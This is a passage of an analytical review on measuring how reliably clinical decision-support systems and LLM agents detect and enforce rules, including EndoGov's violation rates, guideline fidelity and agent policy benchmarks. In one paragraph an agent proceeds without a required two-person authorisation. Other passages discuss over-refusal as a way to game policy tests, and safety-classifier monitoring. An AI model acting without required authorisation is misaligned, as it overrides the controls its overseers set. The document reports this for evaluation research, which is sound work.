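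Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations and record systems, including changes to code sets, upgrades and transfers of rules between computing environments. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug, including both missed and false alerts. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some, such as eye drops, that deliver little of the drug to the rest of the body.

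These alerts used no learned model, and their inputs were structured codes. Direct DNA results may therefore remove much of the uncertainty of RNA inference, but they don't guarantee exposure. If a laboratory renamed the POLE field, for example, EndoGov might fall back on RNA for every patient.

### How to find triggers that nobody saw

The easiest check is to count how often each rule fires. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for anomalies in the firing rates of 226 alert rules. They used visual inspection by experts and statistical process control, which flags counts that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain. If 7% of patients have POLEmut tumours, the chance of seeing none among 60 consecutive patients is about 1.3%, so a rule for these tumours that hasn't fired in that many patients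 deserves investigation.

Counting triggers works well when a rule stops triggering altogether, but badly when missed and false triggers occur together, because they offset each other in the total. According to the figures in its audit table, EndoGov reported 209 dominant triggers (201 real and eight false) when 212 were present. The total was off by only three, although the system had made 19 errors, including 11 missed triggers.

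Reviewing patient records can separate the two kinds of error. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* describes eight malfunctions in one alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure.

 In the kidney-disease trial, researchers traced the causes mainly through record review and feedback from clinicians.

What reviewers can measure depends on which records they open. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, a randomised trial across 38 clinics, researchers reviewed the records of 1,355 patients and confirmed a primary headache disorder in 729. The other 626 either had no confirmed diagnosis or were already seeing a neurologist. The alert's positive predictive value for its intended patients was therefore about 54%. The trial found no benefit for patients' headaches, and most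 of the 15 doctors who gave feedback were dissatisfied because the alert fired for the wrong patients or disrupted their work.

A trigger can also be technically correct but clinically irrelevant. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* covers 3,612 technically valid alerts that a hospital pharmacy team assessed over 22 months. The pharmacists judged 56.0% of the critical alerts and 75.8% of the noncritical ones irrelevant, most often because the software performed poorly, for example because its rules needed refining. Evaluators should decide in advance whether "trigger present" means that a coded condition is true or that the rule was clinically appropriate, because the two definitions can give very different predictive values for the same alert.

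Measuring sensitivity requires checking patients for whom the system reported no trigger. Suppose a system reports a trigger in 100 of 1,000 patients, and reviewers confirm 95 of them. The reviewers then check a random 90 of the other 900 patients and find one missed trigger. That implies about ten misses among all 900, and a sensitivity of about 95/105, or 90%. If they had found two, the estimate would have been 83%. When misses are rare, a sample this small gives an unstable estimate.

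Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting triggers themselves. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, pharmacists entered medication orders known to contain errors into a test version of a hospital's prescribing system. They recorded whether the software gave no help, displayed a warning or blocked the order. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, applies the same idea with simulated patients and orders. Because the testers know which orders are dangerous, they can be sure the system has missed one when it does not respond. However, planted cases may be cleaner than real ones. For example, a test order with a correctly coded drug would not reveal that some real orders use an obsolete code.

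### Triggers in images and conversations

Outside medicine, a trigger may be something software has to recognise in a photograph or a conversation. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARDEN, a system that checks images against written rules such as Meta's content standards. It breaks each rule into simple statements about objects, their properties and their relations, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Vision tools test the statements, and code combines the answers. In this setting, recognising that a rule's conditions hold is the same event as reporting a violation.

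Kim and colleagues compared GUARDEN with direct prompting, in which a vision-language model reads the rules and judges the image in one step. On Meta's standards, direct prompting reported spurious violations at an average rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.0% for GUARDEN. The rates varied widely between rules. GUARDEN reduced the rate from 52.8% to 7.8% for the rule on dangerous organisations, and from 3.3% to 0.2% for the rule on adult sexual exploitation.

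GUARDEN reduced spurious violations while also finding more of the real ones. Its recall (sensitivity) on the same standards was 70.0%, compared with 16.5% for direct prompting, though it still missed three violations in ten. A competing method, ETA, had higher recall than GUARDEN on construction rules (95.8% to 92.9%) and advertising rules (73.4% to 69.8%). Kim and colleagues measured spurious violations only on Meta's standards, so the drop from 12.1% to 2.0% may not carry over to the other kinds of rules.

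An example from GUARDEN shows how a missed fact can cause either kind of error. A British advertising rule forbids gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to children, and GUARDEN encodes it with an exception for advertisers who took steps to limit the risk. The system may miss a violation if its vision tools miss a cartoon mascot, or report a violation that isn't there if they miss the evidence for the exception. The hospital alert that recommended aspirin to patients already taking it probably also missed evidence for an exception.

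Safety classifiers label a chatbot's exchanges safe or unsafe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) measured how they perform when a policy gains a clause they weren't trained on. The added clause prohibits the chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that weren't trained on this clause had a recall about 12 points lower for it than for the clauses they were trained on. A third classifier, whose training covered the clause, had a recall of 0.91 for it.

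Sandoval and Topcu propose a correction that uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate whether a verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdict if it probably is. It uses one estimator for "safe" verdicts, where any error is a miss, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, where any error is a false alarm. After correction, recall on the added clause came within 1.8 points of recall on the trained clauses. Recall on a second dataset also improved, but a gap remained.

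Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the original classifier had passed. False alarms rose in some cases and fell in others. Beaver blocked 8.8% of safe exchanges on the first dataset, up from 1.8%, while WildGuard blocked 6.7%, down from 12.0%. Reporting only the gain in recall would have hidden Beaver's extra false alarms.

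The clause-by-clause figures rely on reference labels from a single language model, GPT-5-Nano, which classified exchanges as safe or unsafe and identified the clause each unsafe one broke. The same labels were used to train the correction. Human labels agreed with the model's safe-or-unsafe labels in 92% to 93% of cases, but that comparison does not test whether the model identified the right clause.

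Sandoval and Topcu also tried to detect new kinds of harmful content without labels, by monitoring the estimated errors. Counting blocked exchanges would not work, because the classifier lets the missed ones through. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 test runs with a single new kind of harm. When they introduced several kinds one after another, retraining the correction in between, two of the later kinds raised no alarm. In their design, people label new examples only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether those two had done any damage. Labelling a random sample of exchanges, whether or not an alarm had sounded, would have given them a way to find out.

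## Governance-layer reliability: whether a recognised rule is enforced

Once a trigger has reached the governance layer, the output should obey the matching rule. The conditional violation rate measures how often it doesn't:

conditional violation rate = V/E

E is the number of cases in which a trigger was present and the system delivered it to the governance layer. V is the number of those cases whose output still breaks the rule. Dai and colleagues call V/E the conditional logic-violation rate (C-LVR).

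Restricting the count to E separates failures to enforce the rule from failures to detect its trigger. Suppose two systems each give the wrong label to 5 of 100 patients with POLEmut tumours. The first misses five mutations and applies the rule correctly to the other 95 patients. The second detects all 100 mutations but violates the rule in five cases. Their conditional violation rates are 0/95 and 5/100. The first system needs better detection, and the second needs a correction to the code that applies the rules.

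E should exclude false triggers. If a system wrongly reports a POLE mutation and then applies the POLE rule, its output agrees with the rule, so counting the case would increase E but not V. A system with many false triggers would then appear to enforce rules more reliably than it does.

### EndoGov's two violations

Dai and colleagues report a conditional violation rate of 0.0% in their audit of 212 dominant triggers and 0.93% in the larger set of 224 patients. The 0.93% comes from two patients with p53abn tumours, to whom EndoGov wrongly applied the exception for stage IA tumours without invasion. Dai and colleagues trace the error to the deterministic code, not the language model.

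The audit left out 12 cases with borderline triggers, including both violations. Adding those two patients to the 201 correctly exposed triggers would give a violation rate of 2/203, or 1.0%. Excluding a patient can be reasonable if nobody can establish which rule applies, but Dai and colleagues must have settled on a correct label for these two, because they had already counted them as violations in the larger set. Borderline cases are also where exceptions apply, so excluding them removes some of the hardest tests of the code.

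The larger figure, 0.93%, does not match two of 224, which is 0.89%. It matches two of 215, which is probably the real denominator because the POLE and p53 rules fired 49 and 166 times, for a total of 215. Nine of those firings were false triggers, and excluding them gives 2/206, or 0.97%. The discrepancy is small, but publishing the counts next to each rate would have prevented it.

In the published rule table, the p53 rule and its exception are the only two hard rules that share a priority but assign different risks. EndoGov normally resolves such ties by choosing the higher risk. That would always cancel the exception, so the program also needs a link marking it as an exception to the p53 rule. This makes the pair an obvious place to look for errors. Two of the control systems, hard rules plus logistic regression and GPT-4o with rules added afterwards, had no violations in the same benchmark.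 The fault is therefore probably in one version of the code, and developers could fix it without changing the design.

### How much zero failures can prove

A test with no failures does not establish a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

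(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The correct sample size for EndoGov's audit is 201, because the 11 cases with missed triggers did not test the governance layer. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1.5%, or about one patient in 67. Two failures in 215 cases are compatible with true rates from about 0.1% to 3.3%, so the observed rates of 0.0% and 0.93% are consistent with each other.

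The limits for single rules are much weaker. With no violations among 48 real POLEmut cases, the true violation rate for the POLE rule could still be as high as 6%. The histology rule decided only five cases, and even if all five were right, the upper limit would be 45%. Showing that a rule fails in fewer than one case in 1,000 requires about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The share of future patients whose combination of findings the code handles wrongly is p. It is not the chance of a random failure, because deterministic code gives the same label whenever it receives the same fields. The limit therefore holds only if future patients resemble the ones in the test.

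Determinism also permits a stronger test, in which testers run every combination of inputs and compare the results with labels that someone else has worked out from the guideline. EndoGov's rules use a handful of fields with a few possible values each, which probably makes a few thousand combinations, and a hard-path decision takes milliseconds. If every result matched, no sampling error would remain for the hard rules, though the labels could still rest on a misreading of the guideline.

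### Replacing the language model

EndoGov's language model has no authority over hard-path decisions, so replacing it should leave the conditional violation rate unchanged. Dai and colleagues tested this by substituting two other models for GPT-4o in the component that makes the final decision:

| Language model | Conditional violation rate | Accuracy | AUC for NSMP patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93% | 0.943 | 0.944 |
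| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.93% | 0.882 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.93% | 0.791 | 0.801 |

The same two violations of mandatory rules occurred each time, even though the system classified about 82 fewer patients correctly with Qwen2.5-72B than with GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the choice of model does not affect how the hard path applies its rules.

The same code processed the same patients each time, so the repetition does not amount to three independent tests of those rules and does not tighten the statistical limits above. The swap also covered only the deciding component. A language model also writes the pathology report, which the histology rule depends on, so changing that model could change which rules fire.

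### The validator and its 26 tests

Dai and colleagues tried to get 26 bad cases past EndoGov's validator, which checks each proposed label against the rules. Eight paired a decision with a rule it contradicted, five had missing fields, eight contained abnormal combinations of inputs, and five lay at the boundary between two stages. The validator caught all 26.

Dai and colleagues conclude that EndoGov's validator is sound but not complete. By "sound" they mean that it flags every decision that contradicts an active rule. A complete validator would catch every decision that breaks the guideline, but EndoGov's can't do this when the trigger never arrives, as in the earlier example of a missed POLE mutation.

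Twenty-six tests can support a claim of soundness but cannot confirm it, and the two p53 violations that passed the validator in the main evaluation are evidence against it. The validator probably missed them because it uses the same fields and exception logic as the code it checks, so an error in that logic appears in both. A second programmer's version of the rules would be a more independent check.

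In a different test, Dai and colleagues added contradictory high-risk findings to the pathology reports of all 48 POLEmut patients. None of the predictions changed, which is evidence that the POLE rule takes priority over such findings.

A validator's interventions can be routine, so their number does not measure errors. EndoGov's validator intervened 261 times in 541 patients, but 253 of those interventions routinely applied hard rules, and only eight concerned inconsistent staging on the soft path. A hospital that treated each intervention as an alarm would get nearly one for every two patients.

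Checking compliance is harder when the validator has to parse free text. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) describes a rule-based checker for small language models that extracts a user's explicit requests, such as a word limit or a number of list items, and checks whether the answer meets them. An audit of 94 "violated" verdicts on requests about the structure of an answer found only 30 correct. Another 49 were measurement errors, such as failing to recognise a numbered list, and 15 came from misreading the request. A violation rate based on those verdicts would mostly have reflected the checker's mistakes. The auditors were AI models, but two of them agreed on 87% of the wider sample.

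Yuan also found that enforcement made some answers unusable. When an answer failed the check, the system told the model which requests it had missed and asked for a new version. In a sample of 60 answers from two models, the number of usable answers fell from 57 to 36. EndoGov avoids this problem because it only replaces one risk label with another, so there is no other content to damage.

### Test cases for one mechanism at a time

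Real patient cases may never trigger some rules, as happened with two of EndoGov's seven hard rules. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) propose testing rules on a fixed set of invented cases instead. Their framework is for systems that help doctors choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection.

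Such a system either recommends a class of antibiotics or abstains. It first checks that the inputs are complete and consistent. Clinical rules then select possible antibiotics, and a governance layer determines whether the system may recommend one. For example, it can veto a broad-spectrum antibiotic when one that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria would do.

Each test case exercises one mechanism, such as a missing input or a veto, and specifies the expected behaviour in advance. The main measure is the share of cases in which the system behaves as specified. A mismatch is easy to trace because each case involves only one mechanism.

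Gárate and colleagues treat abstention as correct in five situations:

- Missing inputs: the record lacks information that the rules need.
- Unknown risk: the patient has a risk factor that the rules cannot assess.
- Conflicting signals: the inputs activate rules that are incompatible with each other.
- Explicit exclusion: the case belongs to a group for which the system must never make a recommendation.
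- Conservative ambiguity: nothing forbids a recommendation, but enough doubt remains that the designers prefer none.

Counting abstention as correct in excluded cases gives designers no incentive to make the system guess. A system also cannot score well by always abstaining, because other cases require a recommendation. Testers should also check the stated reason for abstaining. A system might abstain in an excluded case only because an input was missing, and it would then make a forbidden recommendation once someone supplied it.

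EndoGov handles some of the same situations differently, choosing the higher risk when rules of equal priority conflict and inferring the molecular subtype from RNA when direct results are missing. Whether such behaviour counts as a violation depends on the designers' written policy, so testers need that policy before they can calculate a violation rate.

Gárate and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not test whether the rules are medically right, whether patients benefit, or how often each situation occurs in a hospital. They report no results from running the cases. Testing one mechanism at a time can also miss errors that arise when two rules apply together, as in EndoGov's p53 violations. A fuller set would include a case for every pair of rules that can apply to the same patient.

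### When one model both recognises and applies the rule

Many AI agents have no separate governance layer. A language model receives the policy as text, reads the case and acts. Such a system keeps no record of which triggers it detected, so testers cannot count E directly.

An agent's log sometimes shows that it recognised a rule before breaking it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under a long policy document, describes an agent that needed written authorisation from two named people. The agent searched for the authorisation, noted that none existed and went ahead anyway. But when an agent omits a check, the log may not show whether it overlooked the rule or ignored it.

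Testers can separate the steps by intervention. They run the same cases three times and give the model more help each time:

| What the model receives | Where a failure can still arise |
|---|---|
| The case and the full policy | recognising the rule, working out what it requires, or acting |
| The same, plus the name of the rule that applies | working out what it requires, or acting |
| The same, plus the required action | acting |

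Suppose a model fails in 30% of cases unaided, 12% when told which rule applies, and 4% when told what action the rule requires. Recognition then accounts for about 18 percentage points of failure and working out the required action for about 8, leaving 4 that neither explains. The 18 points may overstate the role of recognition, because naming a rule also draws attention to it. A model that had recognised the rule but would have dropped it later may now follow it.

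The test also needs cases in which the named rule does not apply, since a model might follow any hint it receives. *Aegis* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can violate an airline's booking policy: making a change the policy forbids and refusing a change it allows. Testing only forbidden actions would reward an agent that refuses everything.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, carried out the first two steps with 11 models and 240 cases from fields such as tax and procurement. In one condition the models had to find the relevant rules in the original documents. In the other they received the verified rules and the links between them. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55.3% in the first condition and only 60.4% in the second.

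The average combines very different results across fields. For GPT-6.1-Sol, supplying the rules raised the score in procurement from 26.9% to 43.1%, but made almost no difference for questions about PostgreSQL, a database program (25.5% and 25.2%). Finding the rules was therefore a major obstacle in procurement but apparently not in the database questions. Some of the remaining failures may have been failures of trigger exposure rather than disobedience, because the models still had to collect facts from several files and could miss one even when they had the right rule.

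An agent can fail at the third step because it lacks skill rather than because it follows rules poorly. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) tested agents that already had accurate plans for tasks on websites. They completed only 38.5% of the plans, and about a third of their attempts to open a page by its address used links that didn't exist.

Asking the model about the rule before it acts is an easier alternative, but it has the same problem. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that operated computers and simulated robots under unusual rules. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. On computer tasks, where it didn't have to control a robot arm, it succeeded about 76% of the time. Much of the gap between its scores on the robot questions and the robot tasks was therefore probably due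 to difficulty controlling the arm.

Liu and colleagues also wrote three versions of each task's rule, each requiring different behaviour, so an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one. GPT-6 Astra satisfied all three on 38% of the computer tasks, which was half its success rate on a single version.

### Failure counts, failure rates and obedience by coincidence

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, three times each. Every task came with 25 to 35 rules, which the researchers placed where coding agents normally receive instructions, such as the system prompt or a project file. They judged each rule separately and excluded it if the task gave the model no opportunity to follow or break it. That left 37,616 verdicts:

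| What the rule does | Failures | Eligible cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 6,507 | 27,306 | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 1,758 | 8,443 | 20.8% |
| Expresses a preference | 175 | 1,867 | 9.4% |

Failures to do enough outnumbered failures to hold back by 3.7 to 1, but the tasks also contained over three times as many rules requiring action as rules requiring restraint. The failure rates for the two kinds of rule were therefore almost equal. Anyone looking only at the counts would wrongly conclude that the models were much better at obeying prohibitions.

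A model can also obey a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rules to see what models did by default, though they assigned some labels by judgement instead. They then calculated accuracy on only the rules that oppose the default, and all 12 models did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Similarly, in medicine, a fusion model that labels an aggressive-looking p53abn tumour high-risk may be relying on the tumour's appearance alone, so a POLEmut tumour with the same appearance is a much better test of whether the model obeys rules.

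The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model took part in 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues replaced that judge with another model, the two judges agreed on only 62% of 116 comparable verdicts. The disadvantage on rules that oppose the default doesn't depend on the judge, since it also appeared in the verdicts decided by code alone, where it averaged 13 points. None of these figures is strictly a conditional violation rate, because nobody checked whether the model had recognised that the rule in its instructions applied.

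*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes an insurance rule that the agent must read the policy summary before it checks the caller's authority. An agent can break this rule and still reach the right outcome, so rules about the order of steps need separate checks. Agents broke 35 of the benchmark's 53 hard rules at least once. Each published failure rate counts only the tasks to which the rule belongs.

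### Correct answers and unsafe actions in sales conversations

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, compared a model's answer to a question about a rule with its behaviour in a conversation under the same rule. In the static test, the model received the rule, the facts and one customer request. In the interactive test, it had the same rule and facts, plus a sales goal, a simulated customer, six tools and up to six turns. A log that the model could not edit recorded which actions took place, so merely claiming to have sent a document earned no credit.

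The main experiment used 19 basic situations with 48 variations each, for 912 matched pairs. Eight models, one of them with four additional prompts, produced 21,888 runs. The eight models answered between 89.9% and 99.1% of the static questions correctly. In conversation, they reached a safe ending without a serious violation in only 3.0% to 17.3% of runs. Even among pairs where the static answer was right and both runs finished normally, 82% to 97% of the conversations failed.

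That last figure overstates the conditional violation rate because it also counts conversations in which the model broke no rule but didn't reach a safe ending within six turns. The share of conversations with at least one serious violation is closer to that rate, and is still very high, at between 68% and 93%.

In one of Qin and Zhao's examples, GPT-5 mini correctly separated a confirmed tuition price from unverified future fees in the static test. In the conversation, it offered once more to verify the fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling. This type of violation, continuing after the customer had set a boundary, accounted for about 80% of the unsuccessful conversations across all the runs. Some of the gap between the two tests may therefore reflect a requirement that the static question did not cover, although both tests were based on the same policy.

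Qin and Zhao call the gap an upper bound, because conversation also requires memory, planning and tool use. They had no human ratings to check the automatic scoring, which relies partly on a language model. All the cases in the main experiment restrict what the agent may do, so the researchers can't use them to distinguish good judgement from a habit of refusing. None of the eight models is among the strongest available today.

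When Qin and Zhao replaced the sales goal with neutral assistance for one model, Qwen3-8B, serious violations fell from 67.8% to 53.6% of conversations, so commercial pressure explains part of the problem but not most of it. Telling the same model to check its own drafts did not help, and its safe endings fell from 3.0% to 1.0%. In a separate pilot on 133 cases, adding an independent verifier raised safe endings from 1.5% to 9.0%. This fits the case for enforcing rules outside the model, though the result was still poor.

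### Rules that only advise a person

Most hospital alerts can't enforce a rule. The software detects the trigger and displays a recommendation, which a doctor accepts or overrides. The doctor is then part of the governance layer, and the override rate takes the place of the violation rate.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that, much like the POLE rule, are based on a genetic result, in this case one showing that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had a prior record of such painkillers, but only 4% when there was none. Many may have reasoned that the patient had already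 tolerated the drug, though the override figures don't show whether they were right.

Clinicians override other alerts more often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites an older study in which override rates for drug-interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that the rate for medication alerts in general can exceed 90%.

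Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency-department alert about home medications that also fired when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record, and that doctor was right to dismiss it. To calculate a conditional violation rate, reviewers must decide which alerts were appropriate. Suppose 100 alerts fire, 20 are appropriate, and doctors override 87, including 10 of the appropriate ones. The override rate is 87%, but the conditional violation rate is 10/20, or 50%.

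With advisory rules, poor detection also weakens enforcement. The review describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. People who see that many useless warnings get used to dismissing them and start to dismiss important ones too. A false trigger in EndoGov harms the patient concerned but doesn't make the code less likely to enforce the next rule. In a hospital, reducing false alerts may be the best way to get doctors to follow the correct ones.

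EndoGov's output would also be advice, because Dai and colleagues intend it to support doctors, who make the final decision. The three oncologists who reviewed 20 of its cases gave the hard-path mechanism the highest possible rating for trust. But the conditional violation rate covers only the label the software releases, and nobody has yet measured how often doctors would follow that label.

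## Whether the encoded rules match the guideline

The conditional violation rate is measured against the rules in a system's own database, so it can't show whether those rules misstate the guideline or come from a superseded edition.

Let g(x) be the tier that the current guideline requires for a patient with findings x, r(x) the tier that the encoded rules require, and D(x) the system's output. Patients are at risk when D(x) ≠ g(x), but a test against the encoded rules counts only the cases where D(x) ≠ r(x). If D(x) always equals r(x), that test counts no errors, even if r and g differ for every patient.

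Rule fidelity is the agreement between r and g. Measuring it means going back to the guideline.

### How two researchers compiled the rules

EndoGov's twelve rules come from two tables of risk groups. Concin and colleagues published one in 2021 for ESGO and two partner societies. Oaknin, Bosse and colleagues published the other in *Endometrial cancer* (2022) for the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO).

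For EndoGov, the first author turned each relevant table entry into a rule with a condition, an outcome and a priority. A second researcher checked the rules against the source table, and the two settled discrepancies by rereading the guideline. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a formal validation and give no agreement statistics. They plan a study in which three gynaecological oncologists will rate each rule against the guideline.

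The second researcher's check was a weaker test than translating the guideline again would have been, because people tend to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one. Checking rules one at a time also makes it easy to miss errors in their order of priority.

The two source tables sometimes classify the same tumour differently. A stage II, grade 1 MMRd tumour with few or no cancer cells in the surrounding vessels is high–intermediate risk in the ESGO table and intermediate risk in the ESMO table. EndoGov merges both tables into one list, so a tester has to decide which guideline each rule should match.

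### Three rules against the original tables

The first three rows of this table concern mandatory rules, and the last concerns a soft-path rule. The final column gives the tiers from the 2025 update by Concin and colleagues. Surgeons completely removed all four tumours, and the last two are of the common endometrioid type.

| Tumour | EndoGov's published rules | ESGO 2021 | ESMO 2022 | ESGO 2025 |
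|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLEmut, stage III | low | not assigned | low or high | uncertain |
| p53abn, stage IA, no muscle invasion | high–intermediate | intermediate | intermediate | uncertain |
| MMRd, stage III | high–intermediate | high | high | high |
| NSMP, grade 3, shallow muscle invasion | intermediate | intermediate | intermediate | high |

The POLE rule assigns low risk at any stage. Both older tables support this for stages I and II. For stages III and IVA, a footnote in the ESGO table leaves POLEmut tumours unassigned because of insufficient data. The ESMO table is ambiguous about stage III. Its low-risk row includes stage III POLEmut tumours, with a footnote that they "might be considered" low risk although no data show that omitting treatment is safe. But its high-risk row covers all stage III and IVA tumours, whatever their molecular subtype. EndoGov's low-risk label is therefore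 defensible under the ESMO table at stage III, but neither table supports it at stage IVA.

EndoGov has a rule that assigns high risk to patients with stage IVB cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, but the POLE rule outranks it (priority 1 versus priority 4). Unless the code contains an override that the published table omits, a patient with a POLE mutation and distant metastases would get a low-risk label, which normally means no further treatment.

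Ordinary test data would rarely expose this error, because advanced POLEmut cancer is uncommon. Loukovaara, Pasanen and Bützow (2022), in *Clinicopathologic vs. Molecular Integrated Prognostication of Endometrial Carcinoma by European Guidelines*, classified 604 patients from Helsinki. Thirty had POLEmut tumours, none beyond stage II. Dai and colleagues added high-risk findings to 48 POLEmut cases in their stress test, but changed only the tumours' appearance. If they had raised the stage to IVB instead, an unchanged low-risk label would have looked like another success.

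The p53 exception is a clearer mismatch. EndoGov assigns high–intermediate risk to a stage IA p53abn tumour that has not invaded the muscle of the womb, but the ESGO and ESMO tables both classify it as intermediate risk. Santoro, Angelico and colleagues (2021), in *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer*, read the ESGO table the same way, and Loukovaara and colleagues put one of their patients in the intermediate group on this basis. The exception appears in both tables, although Dai and colleagues describe it as an ESGO clause that modifies a general ESMO rule.

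A difference of one tier can change treatment. Oaknin and colleagues recommend external radiotherapy for the high–intermediate group. For p53abn tumours without muscle invasion, they advise against further treatment in their list of recommendations but elsewhere ask doctors to decide case by case. A system that applied EndoGov's exception perfectly would have a violation rate of zero but still steer these patients towards radiotherapy that the guideline doesn't call for.

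The MMRd rule assigns high–intermediate risk from stage II upwards. This matches the ESGO table for stage II, but both tables put stage III in the high-risk group. EndoGov's general rule for stage III would correct this, but the published table ranks it below the MMRd rule.

The running code may not contain this error, since the execution log suggests that the stage rules determined the results for the advanced MMRd cases. If so, the code follows the guideline more closely than its documentation does, and a programmer who changed the code to match the published table would introduce a mistake. Testers therefore need to check the rules in the running code.

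A rule can also depart from the guideline without being medically wrong. In a trial that Oaknin and colleagues describe, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy brought no observed benefit for patients with MMRd tumours. This result could support placing these patients in a lower tier, but the guideline committee should make that decision. A system described as following the guideline should give the guideline's answer, and a hospital that prefers a different answer should record it as a deliberate local change.

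### How the 2025 update changed the right answer

The 2025 update appeared in August 2025, and the pocket edition, ESGO's *Pocket Guidelines* (2026), followed in February 2026. EndoGov appeared in April 2026 with rules from 2021 and 2022. Using older rules is reasonable for research on archived records, but a hospital that installed the system then would have been using rules that had already been superseded.

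Concin and colleagues assign advanced POLEmut tumours to an "uncertain" group, which is new in this update and also includes p53abn tumours that have not invaded the muscle. EndoGov's four possible labels do not include this group, so it cannot classify either type of tumour correctly.

They also split the NSMP subtype. Low-grade tumours with oestrogen receptors remain in the lower-risk groups unless they have spread further. Tumours that are high-grade or lack the receptors are now mostly high-risk, but if they are confined to a polyp or the lining of the womb, their risk is uncertain.

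Suppose a patient has a grade 3 endometrioid NSMP tumour that has invaded less than half of the muscle, with no cancer cells in the vessels. Under the staging system in use since 2009, this is stage IA. Both older tables give intermediate risk, and Oaknin and colleagues recommend brachytherapy. EndoGov finds no mandatory rule that applies, and its soft-path rule for NSMP tumours that are stage IB or grade 3 correctly gives intermediate risk.

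If the same patient arrives after the update, the tumour is stage IIC, because the International Federation of Gynaecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) revised its staging system in 2023 and the tumour is high-grade and has invaded the muscle. The 2025 guideline puts the patient in the high-risk group, for which it recommends external radiotherapy with chemotherapy. EndoGov still assigns intermediate risk, which is two tiers too low, because its soft-path rule matches any grade 3 NSMP tumour. The conditional violation rate doesn't count this error, because EndoGov has no mandatory rule for this patient.

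A low-grade NSMP tumour without oestrogen receptors can move even further between risk groups. One with shallow invasion and no cancer cells in the vessels was classed as low-risk in 2021 and is now classed as high-risk. EndoGov's fields do not include receptor status, so editing the rules alone would not correct this.

New stage names can also cause an error even when the correct risk group hasn't changed. An MMRd tumour with the same grade and invasion as the first patient's was intermediate-risk in 2021 and still is, but its stage has changed from IA to IIC. If the hospital's records switch to the new system and the rules don't, the tumour will match the "stage II or above" condition in EndoGov's MMRd rule, and EndoGov will assign high–intermediate risk with a stated confidence of 1.0.

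An earlier revision gives some idea of how many patients an update can affect. Loukovaara and colleagues cite a study in which 39 of 594 patients (6.6%) fell into different risk groups under the 2016 and 2021 European systems. A system that applied the 2016 rules perfectly would still have put about one patient in fifteen in an outdated risk group. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for EndoGov and the 2025 update.

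### Reference labels that share the rules' mistakes

Comparing the output with reference labels should catch a wrong rule, but only if the labels come from somewhere else. The CPTAC labels don't meet this condition, and Dai and colleagues describe the resulting test as partly circular. If a misreading of the guideline shaped both the rule and the label, the system would get credit for reproducing it. What a comparison can reveal depends on how the labels were made:

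| Source of the reference label | Reveals a mistranslated rule? | Reveals an outdated rule? | Reveals bad advice in the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own encoded rules | no | no | no |
| Someone else's reading of the same edition | yes | no | no |
| Someone else's reading of the current edition | yes | yes | no |
| What later happened to patients | only with many affected patients | only with many affected patients | possibly |

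The main TCGA labels may have the same weakness. Dai and colleagues note that nearly all patients within each of the POLEmut and p53abn groups share one tier "after guideline mapping", which suggests that these labels also came from the tables.

One of Dai and colleagues' examples suggests a problem with the labels. Patient TCGA-AX-A05Z had a grade 2, stage IB NSMP tumour with no cancer cells in the vessels. A conventional model predicted intermediate risk, and EndoGov predicted high–intermediate. Dai and colleagues present EndoGov's prediction as correct and as a success for its reasoning about ambiguous cases. But both guideline tables give intermediate risk for these findings, and so does EndoGov's published soft-path rule. Unless the record contains something the paper leaves out, the conventional model was right and the benchmark label is wrong.

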